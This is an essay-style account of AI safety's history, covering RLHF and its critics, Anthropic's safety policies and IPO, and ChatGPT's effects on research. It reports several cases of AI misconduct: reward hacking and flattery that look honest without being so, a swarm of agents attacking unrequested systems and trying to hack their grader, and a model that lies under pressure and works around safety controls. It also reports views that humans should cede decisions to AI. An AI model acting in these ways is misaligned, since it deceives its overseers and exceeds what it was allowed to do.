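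AI safety can be both a trading zone and a close-knit community, because people in it may share friends, forums and funders while working for employers with very different interests. This helps its ideas spread, but a researcher who may need a job at one of the companies next year has a reason not to oppose that company.

### Is AI research one field?

*The benefits of being between (many) fields* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2025) describes AI research as moving between disciplines, sectors and national hierarchies rather than occupying a space of its own. It draws on interviews with 90 academics from six university networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. The interviews cast doubt on the assumption, in the theory of strategic action fields, that members broadly agree on what their field is for and who belongs to it.

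Berman and colleagues argue that the lack of an agreed definition of AI is useful to the people involved. A climate scientist or a lawyer can become an AI researcher when money is available and stop being one later. One computer scientist said funders risk everybody suddenly deciding that what they had been doing for ten years "is AI after all". *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024), which is based on the same interviews, reports similar behaviour in AI ethics. As funding for the humanities shrank and large companies said they needed ethicists, some scholars rebranded themselves. Universities and national funders were already rewarding researchers who found industrial partners, so companies did not have to force anyone.

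If AI research has no agreed boundary, it may not make sense to ask whether AI safety has transformed it. But the interviews took place between May 2022 and March 2023, mostly before ChatGPT had much effect on universities, and networks set up to link disciplines attract people who move between them. The machine learning conferences have a clearer boundary. Their members compete for acceptance at the same few venues and mostly agree on what counts as a good result, so they can reasonably be considered a field under the theory. Within that field, AI safety has gained a recognised niche without changing what most researchers pursue.

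## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. AI safety researchers developed it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A few years later it helped turn language models, which predict the next word of a text, into usable chatbots. Safety researchers still disagree about whether that success made AI safer.

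### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, for each attempt at a task, and gradually becomes more likely to do whatever earned high rewards. This works well in a game with a score, but there is no ready-made score for how good an explanation is, and a crude substitute can lead to the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with their cleaning robot.

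RLHF gets the reward from people. They look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, which they can do more consistently than giving marks out of ten. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each output a score, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

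Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the output the person preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The logarithm is natural. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z, the difference between the two scores, into the predicted probability that a person will prefer y₁. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds that one will beat the other.

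Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores a clear explanation at 1.2 and a rambling one at 0.2. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the clear one. The loss is about 0.31 if they do and about 1.31 if they prefer the rambling one, in which case training changes the scores by more.

Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only imitates people's choices, and a main model that chases its scores too far will find strange outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise the average of:

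r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The symbol π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Let β be 0.1. If the starting model gave the clear explanation 1 per cent of the time and the new model gives it 20 per cent of the time, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3.0. The penalty is 0.3, which leaves 0.9 of the original 1.2. Suppose that gushing praise for the question scores 2.0, and that the starting model would have written it once in a million tries but the new model writes it half the time. The ratio is 500,000, its logarithm is about 13.1, and the penalty leaves 0.69. Training would then tend to shift probability from the flattery back to the explanation. If the reward model had scored the flattery at 3.0, the flattery would still have scored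 higher after the penalty. The penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it does not correct them.

### A simulated backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) presented the method as a way to convey goals that are hard to specify. Its six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They linked the problem to Bostrom's concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and wrote that communicating our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

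Others had already trained programs on human ratings, but only on simpler tasks. On harder tasks, a program may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch. A reward model stood in for the human judge, so people had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions. This was a practical answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues had listed the year before.

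In the best-known experiment, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but anyone can recognise a backflip. From each pair of one- to two-second video clips, the researchers chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

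Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning after 700 comparisons. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

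When all the comparisons were collected at the beginning, a program trained to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.

### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the retrained versions InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Christiano and Jan Leike were again co-authors.

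The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful outputs. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. This was much quicker than comparing one pair at a time, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings, then used its scores to train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

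This training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a decline an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The term is γ log π(x), where x is a passage from GPT-3's original training data and γ sets the term's weight.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Most of these contractors had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the result, but contractors who had supplied none had similar preferences.

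People preferred the small model because it did what they asked, not because it had more knowledge. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and produced more toxic text when told to be as biased as possible.

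### Training in 2026

In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects podcast, Timbers and the host, Nathan Lambert, describe how developers moved in 2024 and 2025 towards rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Both had worked on training open models at the nonprofit Ai2. Lambert says that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks that developers probably still use some human preference data, with AI-generated data playing a much bigger part.

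For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, which another language model assesses and combines into one reward. The result depends heavily on how well that model judges.

Many developers now train several specialist models and merge them into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert learns first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. A single model then trains on answers it writes itself, adjusting its word probabilities to be closer to those of the experts.

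American companies disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes training the model towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and mentions crowd workers who still choose between outputs. OpenAI attributes better alignment in GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the original training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer, which makes human choices hard to eliminate completely.

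### Why companies wanted it

Before RLHF, users had to work to get helpful answers from a language model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a mock dialogue about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT also answered as if the premise were true, but in the polite, orderly prose of an assistant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from Lambert's course, credits RLHF with giving ChatGPT direct, concise answers and making it a product that people could use every day.

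The method also needed little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models, an argument that a company with no interest in the dangers of AI could have accepted.

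AI safety has no shared benchmark like ImageNet, but RLHF came close to having the influence on it that AlexNet had on computer vision. RLHF spread because it made models more useful, which gave rivals a commercial reason to copy it. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was good for safety, because developers are unlikely to adopt a technique that makes their models much worse, while critics thought the commercial appeal was the problem.

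### Did it speed up the race?

Christiano defended his work in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT set off a new wave of investment in AI. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

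Christiano also thought the research was necessary. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people cannot tell whether an output is good. Proposed solutions to that problem, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use many of the same methods. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could study where it failed.

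The AI safety company Conjecture replied within weeks in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The reply argues that few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to Christiano might have gone untried for a long time. It adds that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would be large, and that because progress is exponential, a small early gain can bring catastrophe significantly closer.

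The argument from exponential growth is weaker than it looks. Suppose AI capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 5 per cent. The gap between capabilities with and without the discovery keeps widening, but each later milestone arrives only about 26 days early, the time 5 per cent growth takes. The effect on dates compounds only if the discovery also speeds up growth, for example by attracting investment. ChatGPT plausibly did that, so RLHF's effect on dates depends largely on how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success.

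Christiano gave most of the credit to its free and simple chat interface, and to the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. The InstructGPT results partly support his critics. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the full method's answers 73 per cent of the time over those of a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers. That is a clear advantage, though a win rate does not measure how much better the answers were or whether customers would have paid less for the simpler version.

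In the online discussion that followed, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano was willing to accept this as 2 to 5 per cent of total AI investment, broadly defined. He thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. These figures are guesses, but the two sides were closer than the tone of the dispute suggests.

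They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if others had warned him of the commercial effects. Schulman did co-write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its 2021 successor, so he is a poor example of what people outside AI safety would have done.

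Christiano was probably right that the direct effect on timing was small. His case for starting so early is less convincing. He conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, and that he had expected results from models about a hundred times smaller than turned out to be necessary. He said the best argument against the work's value was that researchers could have waited.

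### A surface fix

Other critics worry more about false confidence than about timing. The forum post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* attacks the idea that RLHF has shown alignment to be tractable. According to the post, people who believe this treat alignment as a personality trait that a model shows by doing things people like.

RLHF rewards answers that look good to the person judging them. In one harmless case, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedging highly because they had told contractors to reward humility. A more capable system could learn in the same way to seem honest without being honest, and its judges might not notice.

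Christiano agreed that some outputs look fine but are bad. He replied that researchers can still study models' flaws by training them without RLHF, and that companies lacking RLHF would have hidden the same flaws with cruder methods. This fairly answers the charge that RLHF prevents deeper research, but a well-behaved model may still be untrustworthy. He partly accepted this too, writing that improving RLHF does not automatically count as progress on alignment.

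Recent models still have related problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It lies more often when instructed to, if it judges the harm to be low. In rare cases it also worked around safety controls to finish a user's task. Monitoring caught these cases, but the critics mainly fear failures that go undetected.

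### Absorption, with some change in values

In terms of power, RLHF is a case of absorption, because companies adopted the method without giving safety researchers any new authority over what to build or release. Nobody broke a rule in the process, and no crisis followed. Fligstein and McAdam's account of incumbents copying outsiders fits only loosely, since OpenAI and DeepMind already employed the people who developed RLHF.

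The method also left companies to decide whose preferences counted. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticises the common claim that RLHF makes companies' models conform to human values. Ouyang and colleagues had been more careful. They wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their contractors, who agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, and to instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

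The field's values did change somewhat. Researchers had learned from benchmarks to care about accuracy, but Ouyang and colleagues showed that standard language benchmarks poorly reflected what customers wanted. Developers now routinely train and test models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The companies gave up little by making this change, because customers also wanted models that did as they were told. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that alignment researchers ended up solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

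A conflict between usefulness and safety is a better test of purpose, and InstructGPT's designers faced one when users asked for something harmful. They put helpfulness first during training, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They said that training a model to refuse would require difficult decisions, which they left for later. Companies have since given up some usefulness for safety. Anthropic, for example, knowingly blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 to make misuse harder. Separate programs do this by screening the model's exchanges, so the decision is evidence of a change in priorities but not of what RLHF achieved.

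## Anthropic, from breakaway to leading company

A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021 because they thought they could develop AI more carefully in a company of their own. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, led the group. It included his sister Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, who had worked with him on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and several of GPT-3's developers. Anthropic is now one of the industry's most powerful companies, so its history is a good test of whether people who worry about AI can change the field by rising to the top of it.

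### Why they left OpenAI

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common assumption that the group left over OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He also said the leaders of an AI company need sincere motives, which suggests he had doubts about the motives of OpenAI's leaders.

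The founders had two reasons for building the technology they feared. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. The other reason was the effect on competitors, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that other companies could adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and would have to match its responsible practices to attract the best staff.

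Amodei's later writing somewhat undermines the first reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If so, Anthropic's early access to strong models was worth less to safety research than the founders had hoped. But a company that waited until the models were worth studying would have found it very hard to catch up.

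Anthropic's first backers mostly shared its concerns about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also invested in that round. In 2022 most of a $580 million round came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Google and Amazon then invested billions of dollars and supplied much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic came to depend on large technology companies, as DeepMind and OpenAI had, although having two probably gave it more bargaining power.

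Fligstein and McAdam expect some challengers to start again elsewhere when they can't change a field from within. Anthropic's founders left their employer but stayed in the field, and they were soon selling a similar product to the same customers.

### A trust with power over the board

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, four years before OpenAI's business became one. Its stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Anthropic, 2026). This status protects directors who put the purpose ahead of profit, but it does little to make them do so, since only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose.

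In September 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was meant to defend the company's purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, was one of the first five trustees.

This arrangement may be more stable than the nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Trustees who choose directors one at a time can pick people whom investors respect, which makes a sudden revolt less likely but probably also makes the board less willing to do anything drastic. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. No public dispute has yet shown whether the Trust could make Anthropic give up something its executives and investors wanted.

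### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's most influential tool is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards Anthropic needs once a model has them. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3, for example, requires stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

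According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Few companies have made a promise that could be so costly to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

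Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, which makes it possible to check whether the promise became stronger or weaker:

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; better tracking of compliance | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for automating junior AI research and for greatly speeding up AI progress | Mostly stronger |
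| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Published safety goals and risk reports, with some outside review; no general promise to pause | More open, but less binding |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Stronger |
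| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Anthropic loosened some safety rules just as they were about to matter. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

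One innocent explanation for this pattern is that Anthropic wrote the first version before anyone knew how to measure these abilities, and people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they apply it. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found some lapses of this kind. One set of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and others were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, but it was assessing its own breaches, and it rewrote the rules itself afterwards.

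The February 2026 rewrite is harder to explain as a technical correction. Anthropic (2026) presents it as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. This may be more honest than a promise the company would not have kept, but the original policy was valuable largely because it did not depend on what anyone else did.

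In return, outsiders get much more information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones. In it, Anthropic judges severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour very unlikely, and lists reasons this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December.

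Outsiders may soon see how the newer rules work under pressure. Version 3.1 sets the threshold for speeding up AI research at doubling the rate at which AI improves, not doubling researchers' productivity. The first is harder to reach because progress also depends on computing power. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). METR's measure and the policy's may use different baselines, but the reported speedup is clearly close to the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy that month.

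### Becoming an incumbent

By late 2026, Anthropic was no longer a challenger in the ordinary sense. Its revenue rose 46 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026). In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranked Anthropic's newest public model first when it was run at its highest setting.

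Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, a record total of about $81 billion. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) put the figure at over $1.3 trillion and noted that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

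Anthropic's bills may affect its behaviour more than its share price does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue at October's rate would be $81 billion a year. It therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has already ordered, which makes any promise to slow down harder to keep.

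### Did rivals follow?

Amodei's best evidence for the race to the top comes from recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he doesn't say which practices he means. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

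Safety frameworks are the clearest case of copying. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025. All these frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous abilities in some way. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

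Anthropic probably supplied the template for these safety policies, though METR, then part of another organisation, had helped to develop the idea. Much of the pressure to adopt them came from governments. The British government asked the leading laboratories to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind had released its own a few days earlier.

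By 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without adequate ones. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. Under such provisions, one company's weak safeguards can lead the others to weaken theirs.

Technical methods spread too. In October 2023 Anthropic showed that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, could find parts that people can interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published large studies using the same method in mid-2024. But another group of researchers had published similar results a few weeks before Anthropic, so the method might well have spread without Anthropic.

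Rivals were much less willing to copy decisions that could lose them business. *Core Views on AI Safety* explains that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, saying it contained similar limits. Google reached a broader agreement two months later.

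Anthropic lost customers over both decisions, which is good evidence of its sincerity but also evidence against a strong version of the race to the top. Competitors have copied its documents and research methods, which cost little and can help with recruitment, but when restraint has lost Anthropic customers, they have mostly treated it as an opportunity.

No other company has copied the Trust, and the spread of public benefit status is hard to credit to Anthropic. When OpenAI adopted that status in 2025, other AI companies already had it, and OpenAI was under pressure from two attorneys general.

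Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection that Anthropic therefore gets its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better standards. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. The disagreement depends on how much safety Anthropic's practices provide. Some acceleration is tolerable if they reduce the danger to very little, as Amodei thinks careful work can, but getting rivals to copy them doesn't help much if they fall far short of what is needed.

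### A leader asks the field to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

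He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

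Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with METR. In November Amodei added proposals for legislation and two actions Anthropic would take alone. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

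The Straits Times points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait may set researchers back by much less than 14 days, because they can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, they would do as much in 14 days with the old model as in about 9.3 days with the new one, so they would lose less than five days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 30 days.

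Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car approaching the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. This criticism is fair of the waiting period, which Amodei calls a small first step. Postponing training was more substantial, since it delayed Anthropic by at least six weeks and, according to Amodei, helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

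### Defection or self-protection?

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that when the head of a leading company told the industry to slow down, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours, and some chatbot subscribers have since sued over what they call an illegal agreement to slow down. Fligstein and McAdam associate transformation with defection among incumbents, but if nearly all the incumbents want the same new rule, none of them has defected. The main dissenter was a supplier, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who wanted developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

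A better fit is Goldstone and Useem's argument that incumbents often start change themselves. Like Gorbachev, Amodei called for reform from a position of strength, though his proposals, unlike Gorbachev's, might protect that position.

Trent thinks this is their purpose, and describes the word "frontier" as working like a moat. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which is winning the race and would have to change less than its rivals. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

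Karpf's point about evaluators is strong, because Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement at any time. His claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less convincing now. The first essay already asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. The second asks for a federal law that would let states go further in most areas and would not weaken companies' liability for harm. However, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws.

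A limit on the pace of development that applies to every company preserves their current ranking, so the leader has a selfish reason to support one. It has much less reason to delay its own next model while competitors continue. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it is a modest sacrifice for someone who thinks the danger may be months away. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

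Anthropic's breakaway has so far changed which companies are incumbents more than it has changed their goals. Anthropic has made safety reports and frameworks a normal part of the business, but it still competes to build the most capable model. A long delay that made it lose the lead would be much stronger evidence of a new purpose.

### Who should make the decisions

In late November 2026 Anthropic's rivals began to use the language of human control against it. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Altman argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic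 answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd", Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its story. The views of some employees are not company policy, and Wang and Altman had an obvious interest in making a competitor look dangerous. Amodei also said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Many important decisions fall between those two, including how far to let a model work on its own successor, work that Anthropic's new rule permits from the fifteenth day.

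## ChatGPT's release and the contest over AI rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and learn the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that a million people signed up within about a week. Less than a year later, politicians from the United States, China and Europe met in England to discuss the dangers of AI.

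ChatGPT's release affected at least three fields, though not in the same way: the AI industry, university research on language, and government policy on AI.

### Money, attention and careers

In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly promised OpenAI another $10 billion. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* repeats OpenAI's figure of 100 million users in two months, and claims that ChatGPT had redirected the whole technology industry by then. That exaggerates the speed of the change, since Google did not merge its two AI laboratories until April, but some smaller companies changed direction that fast. Nazneen Rajani, then at Hugging Face, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that her manager called within weeks of the release to say that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that everyone else would have to build large models or train them to follow instructions. Until then, she said,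 researchers there had mostly worked on whatever they wanted.

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 people about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. One of them, R. Thomas McCoy, said that a competitor often makes a single project obsolete, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. At a leading NLP conference a week after ChatGPT's release, people asked each other whether the conference would be the last. Some doctoral students formed support groups. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "existential crisis", but also compares it to 2005, when much larger statistical models upset research on machine translation and left plenty of problems unsolved.

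Other people gained from the release. Rajani raised money for a start-up, and researchers who had rarely spoken to a journalist appeared on television or testified before Congress. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of large language models, counted only five working days between January and June 2023 when no journalist contacted her. Julian Michael left NLP for alignment research, a small example of migration, which Fligstein and McAdam list as one way a crisis can end.

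### Whose shock was it?

ChatGPT was close to a textbook exogenous shock for NLP researchers. Sam Bowman told Quanta Magazine that academics saw the people in industry building ever larger models as outsiders, and that the two groups seldom talked. OpenAI was therefore an invader in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, and it did not need NLP reviewers to approve of ChatGPT. But the field was already divided when ChatGPT came out. In a survey in the summer of 2022, NLP researchers disagreed sharply about whether larger models could solve most problems, and Michael thought the field was in crisis even before the survey.

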